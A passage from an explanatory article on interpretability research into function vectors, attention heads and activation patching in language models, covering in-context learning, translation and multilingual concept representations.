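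| C | 0.11 | 0.01 | -0.01 | 0.00 | (5, 5, 5) |

An experimenter who keeps two heads keeps A and B, so the English-to-French vector is (2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, -1) = (2, 3, 0). If the final token of the zero-shot prompt "cloud →" has the state (1, -1, 4) at the chosen layer, adding the vector changes it to (3, 2, 4). Head C writes the longest vector of the three, but the procedure leaves it out because patching it doesn't help the model find the answer. The effects are smaller in real models, where the most influential head raises the correct answer's probability by about 0.05 on average in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and by about 0.04 in Llama 2 70B.

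Shuffling the answers in step 3 leaves them in French, so a corrupted translation prompt still shows the output language and hides only which answer belongs to which word. A head that carried only "answer in French" would therefore score close to zero, even if the model couldn't translate without it. Heads that carry both the operation and the language can still score well, and their average outputs then add the language to the vector.

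### What the vector does to a new prompt

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and three sizes of Llama 2. They used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, because accuracy on most tasks stopped improving much beyond that number. In the larger models, they used 20 heads for Llama 2 7B, 50 each for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B. In every model, they used roughly 2 to 3% of the heads.

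"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" covers more than 40 tasks and focuses on six: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. The table gives average accuracy on these six, with the function vector added about a third of the way through the model.

| Model | Zero-shot prompts: without / with vector | Shuffled answers: without / with vector |
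|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% / 57.5% | 39.1% / 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% / 57.1% | 32.5% / 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% / 83.8% | 52.3% / 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The shuffled prompts give higher figures partly because they already show the format and the kind of word required. On 34 further tasks, the vector brought zero-shot accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, it had little effect on a few of these tasks, such as giving synonyms or naming an athlete's sport.

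Adding the whole average state at the same layer of GPT-J gave only 9.5% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, so adding the selected heads' outputs works much better than adding the whole state. The 9.5% result isn't a fair comparison with the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, who replaced the receiving state instead of adding to it.

With the function vector added, GPT-J reached 44.7% on zero-shot English-to-French translation prompts. The vector must therefore carry some information about the output language, as the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues do, even though step 3 didn't select heads for carrying that information.

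The vector also worked in formats other than the original "Q:" and "A:". With 20 other templates, GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. The vector also had an effect in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it wrote "finite". Across five sentence frames, the antonym vector produced the right word within five tokens in 46 to 68% of cases, and the English-to-French vector did so in 19 to 51%.

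GPT-J sometimes kept writing in French after translating the word, which Todd and colleagues take as a sign that the vector captures more than single-word translation. But they added the vector again at every new token in these tests, so the French may have continued because of the repeated additions rather than because one addition permanently changed the model's output language.

### Why later layers must do part of the work

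The vector works best in the early and middle layers, and its effect then drops sharply to almost nothing. The drop comes around layers 20 to 25 in Llama 2 13B (40 layers) and after layer 48 in Llama 2 70B (80 layers). If the vector simply raised the scores of the answer words, it should also work at the last layer, because the output matrix reads that layer's state directly. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector doesn't perform the task itself but causes later layers to perform it.

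They support this with an argument from antonyms. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to the representation of "big" gave "small", and that adding v to "small" gave "big". Then

```
big + v = small
small + v = big
so 2v = 0
```

Only a fixed offset of zero can satisfy both equations. Yet a single antonym vector makes the model produce antonyms for words on both sides of such pairs. In a similar test, a single vector for naming the next item made GPT-J answer "Monday" to "Sunday" and "a" to "z". Some computation in the later layers must therefore depend on the input word.

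A remaining possibility is that the vector mainly supplies a list of plausible answers. Applying the logit lens to the vectors gives some reason to think so. The top tokens for the capitals vector are cities, and those for the past-tense vector are mostly past-tense verbs. To test whether the list is enough, Todd and colleagues used optimization to build new vectors with the same reading under the lens as the original. One version matched its 100 highest-scoring tokens and another matched all 50,000 or so. They then used these as function vectors on zero-shot prompts in GPT-J:

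| Task | Original vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens are clearly not enough for most tasks. The last column is harder to interpret. The full distribution has far more entries than GPT-J's residual stream has dimensions, so an exact match would determine nearly everything about the vector except its length. High accuracy in that column, as for translation, may only mean that the optimization nearly rebuilt the original vector.

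For translation into French, the top tokens aren't French words. Todd and colleagues describe them as nonsense, and the German and Spanish vectors give similar results. This is some evidence against the idea that the translation vector works by directly raising the score of every French word.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, where Zheng and colleagues found their local task vectors. Induction heads would attend there too, because they find what followed the current token earlier in the text and predict it again. When the current token is the colon before the missing answer, what followed the earlier colons is the earlier answers. Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J also behave as induction heads on random text, so the selected heads and the induction heads could have been the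 same group.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. To score a head for induction, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measured the head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. Their function-vector score is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE), averaged over tasks. They call the top 2% of heads on the first score induction heads and the top 2% on the second function-vector heads.

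In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be slightly deeper in the model. The two scores are still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of the heads with their averages across all tasks, which removes information specific to the current task. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to choose the heads. Accuracy fell more when they ablated function-vector heads than when they ablated induction heads, especially in larger models, but ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

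In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. By contrast, removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. Most of the apparent contribution of induction heads therefore came from heads that scored high on both measures. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

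The comparison is somewhat uneven because the first group of heads was selected for its effect on few-shot answers and the second for its attention pattern, so we would expect the first group to matter at least as much. The ablations still add to the CIE, which shows only that a head's output can help a model given misleading demonstrations. They show that models need the first group to answer well from correct demonstrations, and because they use new tasks, this result is less likely to be an artifact of how the heads were selected.

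The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Yin and Steinhardt tried a measure closer to Atkinson and Harsha's definition, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th token of ordinary text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Earlier work that attributed in-context learning to induction heads had often used this measure.

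Some function-vector heads may begin as induction heads. In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads. They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism from which some heads develop the more useful function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so function vectors probably don't explain the early improvement.

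### How single demonstrations contribute

Todd and colleagues average over many prompts, which hides how the demonstrations in one prompt combine. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues computed a separate function vector for each prompt, by adding up what the selected heads write at its final token. They then isolated each demonstration's contribution by preventing the final token from attending to any of the others. This gave one vector v_i per demonstration, and they looked for weights that would recover the vector of the whole prompt:

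```
v(prompt) ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + ... + w_n v_n
```

Wang and colleagues fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so the weights depend on a demonstration's position but not on its content. In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector, where 1 means the same direction, and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. Adding the sum to zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the accuracy that the true vector gave.

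Some of this additivity follows from the architecture, since an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. The finding goes further because one weight per position is enough for all the selected heads together and for many different prompts. It also supports part of Dong and colleagues' conjecture, that the task representation is a weighted sum over demonstrations, but it doesn't test their stronger claim that this sum works like one demonstration.

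The weights also depend on how much the demonstrations reveal about the task. In a past-tense prompt, "cut → cut" fits both the past tense and copying, whereas "go → went" fits only the past tense. Translation pairs like "table → table" are ambiguous in the same way, and Todd and colleagues removed words with similar forms in both languages from their translation data. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for every unambiguous one and recorded where the function-vector heads attended.

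They compared the normal model with one in which the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other. Even in the restricted model, the heads tended to attend more to unambiguous demonstrations, but this preference was much stronger in the normal model. In a past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention in the restricted model and 61% in the normal one. When the prompt had no ambiguity, the heads mainly favoured recent demonstrations, and letting the demonstrations attend to each other made attention more even.

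Attention between demonstrations could improve the function vector in two ways: by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to, or by changing what they copy from them. Where a head attends depends on how well a query vector from the current token matches key vectors from earlier tokens, and what it copies are value vectors from those tokens. Wang and colleagues took queries and keys (QK) from either the normal or the restricted model, did the same for values (V), and measured the accuracy F(QK, V) of the resulting function vector for all four combinations. With 1 for the normal model and 0 for the restricted one, the contribution of the queries and keys is

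```
φ_QK = 1/2 [F(1,0) - F(0,0)] + 1/2 [F(1,1) - F(0,1)]
```

This is the gain from normal queries and keys, averaged over the two possible choices of values. The contribution of the values is defined the same way, with the roles exchanged. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the queries and keys usually contributed more than the values, and more consistently. Normal values sometimes improved the vector and sometimes made it worse.

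Wang and colleagues tested what directs attention in ambiguous prompts by replacing either the demonstrations or the query word when computing the final token's query vector. In most tasks, replacing the demonstrations moved attention away from the unambiguous ones, while replacing the query word mainly reduced attention to demonstrations overall. In the capitalization task, however, the query word had more influence on which demonstrations received attention.

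This differs from the simplified transformers in Dong and colleagues' theory, where applying W_est to a new input x weights each answer y_i by the similarity of x_i to x, so the most similar demonstrations count most. In the language models, a demonstration's influence in most ambiguous tasks depended on how clearly it identified the task. That makes sense for "cloud", because the model can translate it without a demonstration about weather but needs one that rules out copying.

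### Does adding the vector reproduce the normal mechanism?

A few-shot prompt and an added function vector can produce the same answer through different computations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve looked for such a difference. To show what a faithful edit looks like, they first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then changed part of the model's internal representation of the current state without changing the text.

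The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after edits to random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so later layers were using the edited value as a state, and the edit was not just pushing the model towards a fixed answer. A function vector for the same task produced similar behaviour, giving the intended next state in 64% of cases under the first set of rules. But it made a largely different internal change, with at most 13.4% of its squared length in the subspace that held the state.

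For word tasks, they used the past tense in Qwen2.5 7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 prompts each. They chose these settings because function vectors worked well there. They ran each prompt with shuffled answers and again with correct answers. The natural change is how the final token's state differs in the correct run from the shuffled run, measured after the layer where they add the vector.

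If the function vector recreates the natural state, copying that state from the correct prompt should work at least as well as adding the vector, and the vector should still work when shrunk to the size of the natural change. The table shows the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one, scaled so that 1 is the rise from copying the natural state at every remaining layer. This includes the last layer, so it also copies the correct prompt's own prediction.

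| Change to the final token in the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state, one layer only | 0.014 | -0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same full size | 0.665 | -0.028 |
| Random direction, same full size | 0.175 | -0.316 |

Neither expectation held. The natural state and the function vector at natural size both had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense, so the past-tense vector's success there doesn't show that it represents the past tense. In Llama, only the translation vector had a clearly positive effect.

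Shih and colleagues also added vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one, keeping any changes the layers in between had made in response. In all 14 cases, covering four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the model. The earliest subtractions that left much of the effect were at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and blocks 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The models had therefore not quickly turned the vector into a task state that could persist without it.

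These results undermine the inference that, because adding the vector produces the task, the model normally has that vector at that size and layer. They also make "trigger" a misleading name for the vector, if a trigger is something the model no longer needs once it has acted. The vector may be better described as a signal that stays in the residual stream until later layers use it. That would fit both the finding that subtraction keeps working until a late layer and Todd and colleagues' finding that vectors added in late layers have almost no effect.

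The failure of the natural state counts less against the function-vector account than it seems to, because the tests were run at early layers. Shih and colleagues built the Qwen vector from three heads, apparently in layers 16 to 18, and the Llama vector from one head in layer 13, but they ran the tests at blocks 7 and 8. On an ordinary prompt, those heads haven't written anything by then. If the natural state is restored at block 7, the heads will still read the shuffled demonstrations in later layers and write what they normally write for a shuffled prompt. Under the function-vector account, this patch should therefore fail. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may construct the task state in later layers.

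The early layer probably also inflates the size ratios, since the two runs have had little chance to diverge by that point. The ratios also depend on the multipliers that Shih and colleagues chose for strong steering, 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. If the reported lengths include these multipliers, as the description suggests, the heads' unscaled outputs are about 5 times the natural change in Qwen and 2.6 times in Llama. Todd and colleagues used no multiplier, though they summed more heads. They also included heads from as late as layer 24 of GPT-J in the sum they added at layer 9, so their procedure could not have exactly recreated the normal state at layer 9.

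The objection doesn't apply to several results that don't depend on injection. In the CIE test, the experimenter replaces a head's output in its own layer with an average of its normal outputs, without enlarging it. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations only remove what the heads add. Wang and colleagues' weighted sum describes outputs from ordinary prompts, although they also chose the scale that worked best when they added vectors to new prompts. The evidence that these heads carry task information in normal runs is therefore better than the evidence that an added vector reproduces what they do.

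Hendel and colleagues' patches also show that a single token's unaltered hidden state, if taken from a suitable layer, can be enough to make a model perform a task, even when the prompt demonstrates a different one. Repeating Shih and colleagues' patch just after the selected heads, at about block 18 in Qwen and block 13 in Llama, would show whether this also holds in those models.

Their translation test does not measure how the model represents the output language, because the correct and shuffled prompts both contain Spanish answers and the incorrect answer used for comparison is also Spanish. A state that encoded only "answer in Spanish" would be much the same in both runs and would favour neither answer.

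## Translating single words: the output language is set before the concept

To locate the output language, Dumas and colleagues paired prompts that share only the template and the operation. The source prompt translates one concept from German into Italian, and the target prompt translates another from French into Chinese. With one of the five demonstrations shown for each, a pair could look like this:

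```
source:  Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"  ...  Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
target:  Français: "fourmi" - 中文: "蚂蚁"  ...  Français: "citron" - 中文: "
```

Without a patch, the right answers are "libro" (BOOK in Italian) and "柠檬" (LEMON in Chinese). After a patch from source to target, four answers are possible, because either prompt could supply the language and either the concept. Dumas and colleagues tracked the probability of each answer over 200 prompt pairs, built from 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. They discarded any pair of concepts whose words share a first token, because the same probability would have counted for both.

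### Patching the final token at each layer

They patched the final token of Llama 2 7B one layer at a time.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | Prompt that supplied the language | Prompt that supplied the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "柠檬" (LEMON in Chinese) | target | target |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" (LEMON in Italian) | source | target |
| 17 to 31 | "libro" (BOOK in Italian) | source | source |

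The boundaries are approximate. Dumas and colleagues start the last range at layer 16 in one place and 17 in another. The fourth answer, "书" (BOOK in Chinese), never became likely.

As in the toy model, the mixed answer in the middle row, "limone", means that the language reached the final token before the concept, or at least before enough of BOOK had arrived to compete with LEMON. Averaging over 200 pairs can't explain this row. If language and concept always arrived together, but at layer 11 for some pairs and layer 17 for others, the average for the layers in between would be a mixture of "柠檬" and "libro", with hardly any "limone".

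The middle row also shows that later layers didn't restore Chinese. The five Chinese answers were still in the prompt with their states unchanged, so heads after layer 12 could have attended to them and written the target language again. If they did, it wasn't enough to change the answer. This fits Sia and colleagues' finding that Llama 7B doesn't need to attend to the demonstrations from around layers 13 to 15 onward. However, where a head attends depends partly on the current token's state, which here came from an Italian prompt. Later heads may therefore be able to supply a missing language even if they don't replace one already in the state.

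The patch doesn't show when the model computes the meaning of "citron". The model may do this much earlier, at the word's own token, and only later copy the result to the final token. The order is also different in factual recall, where the output language appears after the relation being queried.

Within the middle range of layers, a state from a German-to-Italian prompt worked on a French word. The final token's state at that stage therefore either doesn't specify German as the input language or specifies it in a way that need not affect later layers.

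Dumas and colleagues also tested what the final token's state contains in later layers. They copied that state from the source prompt to the end of a prompt that only demonstrates repetition, with items such as "king" and "hello". When they copied it at layer 16 or later, the model produced BOOK in Italian. The repetition prompt involves no translation and contains no word for a book, so both the concept and the language must have come from the copied state.

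The order was the same in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Llama 2 70B. The peak for "limone" was lower in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which Dumas and colleagues take as a hint that these models compute the language and the concept in more overlapping layers. A lower peak could also come from variation between prompts. If the gap spans two layers in every pair but starts at different layers, the average at any one layer will be low.

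### Shared concepts or separate translations

When later heads read "citron", they could copy the concept LEMON to the final token, or they could copy something specific to the French word, which the model would then have to translate. Dumas and colleagues call these possibilities H1 and H2.

Under H1, the model represents concept and language independently. It determines the output language, identifies the concept, and converts the concept into a word of that language in its last layers. In the simplest version, the state at a word is a sum of two vectors:

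```
z(BOOK in German) = z(BOOK) + z(German)
```

The two vectors lie in orthogonal subspaces, so either one can change while the other stays the same.

Under H2, the representation of a concept always depends on its language. The model determines the output language, then the input language and the language-specific version of the word, and finally applies a translation routine for that pair of languages. For ten languages, H1 needs 10 output routines, one per language, while H2 needs 90 translation routines, one per ordered pair.

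Both hypotheses are compatible with the output language being set before the concept, and both predict that patching the word to be translated, instead of the final token, changes the concept but not the language. This patch, described earlier, works when it starts at any layer up to 15. It must also cover all later layers, because the concept enters the final token over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. With this patch, the model output "书", which is the new concept in the original language. That combination never appeared when Dumas and colleagues patched the final token.

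Success here doesn't favour either hypothesis, although failure would have counted against both. Patching from the first layer onward is almost the same as typing the German word "Buch" into the French slot of the prompt. A model with a separate German-to-Chinese routine could also translate that word, if it identified the input language from the word itself rather than from the French demonstrations.

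### Averaging one concept over five language pairs

To decide between H1 and H2, Dumas and colleagues translated the same source concept in five prompts with different languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the states at the last token of the word and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, again from a chosen layer onwards. If H1 is right, the average is

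```
z(BOOK) + 1/5 [ z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian) ]
```

If the five languages share a concept representation, averaging keeps the concept at full strength and reduces each language's contribution to a fifth. If H2 is right, there is no shared component, so the average blends five language-specific representations. Dumas and colleagues expected these to interfere with one another and make the correct answer less likely.

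The probability of the source concept in Chinese stayed high when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, and was even higher than with the single German source. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which languages that yield a good representation of the concept make up for those that don't. They found the same improvement in the other four models and in Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

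They also averaged over five prompts that kept German and Italian fixed and varied only the demonstrations. This didn't raise the probability, so the gain came from the variety of languages, not from averaging out the influence of particular demonstrations.

Every patch that starts at or before layer 15 also replaces the states at layers 16 to 20, where the final token gets the concept. The success of patches that start at layer 0 is therefore mainly evidence about the middle layers, and doesn't show that words already have a language-neutral representation at layer 0.

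The averaged states also worked outside translation. Dumas and colleagues wrote prompts that define words, with demonstrations such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and patched the average onto the word to be defined. They used a separate language model to score the output's similarity to definitions from BabelNet. With this patch, Llama 2 7B's definitions scored about as well as those from ordinary prompting, or better. Averages from translation prompts and definition prompts gave similar results, which suggests that the state at a word doesn't depend much on the task. The score measures only broad similarity of meaning, so it could miss small differences between languages.

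### What H2 predicts for an average

The argument against H2 depends on the five language-specific items interfering with each other, but they might not. All five are versions of BOOK, and the correct Chinese answer for each is "书". Suppose that the model stores each language's version of BOOK in its own direction with a strength of 5, and that a separate routine for each language raises the score of "书" in proportion to that strength.

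| State at the word | Strength in each of the five directions | Total support for "书" |
|---|---|---|
| German only | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Average of five languages | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |

In this linear example of H2, the average works exactly as well as a single language. Performance would drop only if weak inputs failed to activate the routines, or if traces of other words masked them. Both are plausible in a real transformer, so the result is still evidence against H2, though weaker evidence than Dumas and colleagues suggest.

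Chinese is both the output language and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average comes from the Chinese word the model has to produce. Some of the gain over the German source could come from copying that word.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment with a stricter choice of languages, leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For translation from French into English, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. They tested EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points during training. They also used a larger vocabulary of 398 nouns, which human translators had translated into every language. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was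 right, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token.

For most language pairs, accuracy with the averaged patch was about the same as or higher than when the model translated the same concept normally. This was already true early in training. When the output language was Chinese, the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Chinese. But when the output language was Russian, no language in the average used the Cyrillic alphabet, so copying can't explain the success there.

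These results also make H2 less plausible given EuroLLM's training data. For the first 90% of training, the translated texts mostly paired other languages with English, so the model would have had few direct examples from which to learn a separate routine for translating Finnish into Russian. Under H1, it can instead combine what it has learned about each language.

### Better translation or a different choice of meaning

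Körner and colleagues included a control in which the source and target prompts used the same pair of languages. Accuracy was similar to ordinary translation in some cases and lower in others, especially for languages with less training data. They infer that the patch doesn't completely remove the original word's influence. The patch itself can therefore reduce accuracy, so averaging over languages produces a net gain only if its benefit is larger than this loss.

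They then read the outputs to find out what had improved. In some cases, the model had translated a different meaning of the word from the one in the dictionary. French "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado", and the model gave "avocado" in normal translation but the expected "attorney" with the averaged patch. Words in the other languages don't share this ambiguity, so the average favours the meaning they have in common. For Spanish "mañana", the patch changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow". The patch also stopped the model from copying some French words that look like English ones. For example, the model translated "tour" as "tower" instead of repeating it.

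These cases weaken the claim that averaging improves the model's ability to translate. If anything, they fit H1, which requires only that the average remains usable, because averaging can favor the shared meaning only if the states for that meaning overlap across languages. They also suggest a more specific explanation for the control with German and Italian fixed. Five prompts that contain the same German word repeat its ambiguity, so averaging them doesn't resolve it.

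Many of the remaining errors were close to the right answer, such as "dress" for "skirt" and "drink" for "liquor", and partly correct answers were more common than completely wrong ones. An averaged state can evidently specify the general kind of thing but not always the exact word. For the rarest nouns translated from French or Spanish into English, the averaged patch produced more errors than ordinary translation, perhaps because the model has not aligned rare words well across languages.

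### A shared space can still lean towards English

H1 doesn't imply that the shared representation is neutral between languages. A model could turn every input word into something close to its English equivalent and then translate from there. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues had raised this possibility for Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, partly because the logit lens shows English words in intermediate layers.

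The averaging experiment can't rule it out. If the state at every word contains the same English-leaning component e, the average of k languages is

```
1/k Σ [ z(BOOK) + e + z(language_i) ]  =  z(BOOK) + e + 1/k Σ z(language_i)
```

Averaging reduces only what differs between the inputs, so e stays at full strength. Leaving English out of the average, as Körner and colleagues did, doesn't remove e either, because the model would add e to words from every language.

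In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) ask whether multilingual models work in an English-centred space, a language-agnostic one, or one specific to the input language. They argue for the first, using longer texts generated by Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Aya 23 35B and Mixtral 8x22B. In one experiment, they built steering vectors for topics such as animals from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and added them while the model wrote in one of these languages. They counted a trial as successful if the target word appeared and the text remained coherent. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than the others, including those built from the language the model was writing in.

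They reason that a universal space would make vectors from all languages work about equally well. But English vectors might work better even if the shared space isn't biased towards English. A model that has seen far more English may represent English sentences more consistently, which would give a better estimate of the topic.

Another of their experiments blended a fact in two languages. They took the model's states for "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch equivalent, and mixed them in varying proportions:

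```
h_mix = α h(Dutch) + (1 - α) h(English)
```

Accuracy on the mixed states generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed with α. This is close to what H1 predicts, since blending preserves the fact while the language varies separately. But the models also tended to answer in English, so the same models can pass a blending test like that of Dumas and colleagues and still show signs of an English bias.

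That tendency doesn't have to come from the concepts. A model could represent facts in a language-neutral way and still be more likely to output English words. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that the output reverts to English when the vector for the current language is ablated, and attributes this partly to a bias in the output matrix.

Körner and colleagues tested the concepts themselves more directly. They compared their average with a state taken from a prompt that only copies English words, such as "curtain" to "curtain". If the shared space were essentially English, this state should work at least as well as the average for every output language. Early in training, it worked best for English output, though the average was close behind. For Chinese and Russian output, it was never better than the average and sometimes worse. EuroLLM's concept space therefore doesn't seem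 to be simply English, even though half of the model's training data in the first phase was English.

The answer may depend on the training data. In OLMo 2 7B, trained on a corpus meant to be English, the English state generally worked better than the average. In Apertus 8B, whose training data covered 1,811 languages, the difference was much smaller. But Körner and colleagues tested only English output in these two models, so the advantage in OLMo 2 may again reflect how easily the model produces English rather than how it represents concepts.

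### Effects of a second training language

A shared representation can also depend on which languages the model learned. To isolate this effect, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each and the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French, Persian and German.

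The internal coordinates of two separately trained models don't match, so Mukherjee and colleagues first rotated one model's space to fit the other's, using 3,000 common English words. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts such as red versus white. "Wedding dress", for instance, might lie closer to red in a model that has also learned another language. For each contrast, they computed

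```
D = average over concepts of | position in model A - position in model B |
extra difference = D(English-only, bilingual) - D(English-only, English-only with another seed)
```

The subtraction is necessary because two English-only models trained from different random seeds also differ. The table gives results for the models' contextual states, the vectors the layers build from the token embeddings.

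| Quantity kept equal | English documents | Average D between seeds | Median extra difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English training steps | shared | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| English training steps | separate | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training steps | shared | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training steps | separate | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The extra difference was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. On average it was largest in the middle layers, where Dumas and colleagues also located shared concepts. But it was small, at 7 to 17% of the difference produced by changing the seed. When the models were trained on equal amounts of English, it was about the size of the standard deviation between pairs of English-only models. Each bilingual condition also had only one seed, so the results for individual languages are uncertain.

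The second language also affected simple, concrete words like those in the translation experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues included 100 basic physical terms, such as names of body parts, as a control for concepts with cultural associations. These terms shifted at least as much as the main set, with an average extra difference of 0.48 compared with 0.39.

These findings are compatible with H1, which holds that a single model represents BOOK in much the same way whether the prompt contains "Buch" or "libro". *Double Trouble* compares different models and finds that the position of an English concept depends on what else the model learned. A model could use one representation of WEDDING DRESS for every input language, even if all of those languages shaped it during training. Mukherjee and colleagues measured only internal states, so it is unknown whether such shifts affect what a model writes.

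### Simple nouns and short prompts

Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 picturable things in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary. Words like "book" and "lemon" have close equivalents in most languages, so a shared representation is easier to form for them than for the paper's own example, "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues added abstract and less common words, but both studies used only nouns. Function words such as articles and prepositions may behave differently, because their use depends more on each language's grammar.

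In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, a shorter, earlier account of the experiments, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) also caution that they used only very simple translation prompts. Each prompt names its output language five times in the demonstrations and once more just before the answer, so the model has little to infer about the language. The concept appears only once, at the end. This arrangement could favour the order they found, and a prompt that places the query before any indication of the language would test that.

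## Recalling facts in ten languages: the relation arrives before the language

The translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues named the output language in a label right before the answer. A sentence such as "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") has no label or demonstrations, so only the language of the sentence indicates that the answer should be in Spanish. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) used such sentences to study when information about the output language reaches the final token. It also varied what the sentence asks for, which the translation experiments kept constant.

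### Facts, models and languages

Each fact consists of a subject (Germany), a relation (capital of) and an object (Berlin), which the model has to supply. Fierro and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from the multilingual dataset mParaRel. They used English and ten other languages: Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew, Persian and Arabic.

Two of the three models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion, 42 layers), are decoder-only, like Llama and Gemma. The third, mT5 (3.7 billion), is an encoder-decoder. Its encoder reads the whole sentence, with a placeholder where the object belongs. Its 24-layer decoder then generates the object, using cross-attention to read the encoder's final states.

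The analysis includes only facts that the model completed correctly, so the results describe successful recall. EuroLLM correctly completed 1,913 of the facts in Spanish but only 42 in Japanese, and XGLM correctly completed six in Japanese.

Fierro and colleagues first blocked the final token's attention to chosen words, a few layers at a time. In all three models, blocking the subject did the most damage in later layers, while blocking the other words did damage at many depths. The other words convey both the relation and the sentence's language, so this test couldn't separate the two.

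### Changing relation and language separately

They then patched the final token's state, one layer at a time, from an English source prompt into a target prompt. They paired the prompts in three ways:

| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Possible mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" |
| Language and subject | "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" | "Berlin" (English) or "París" |
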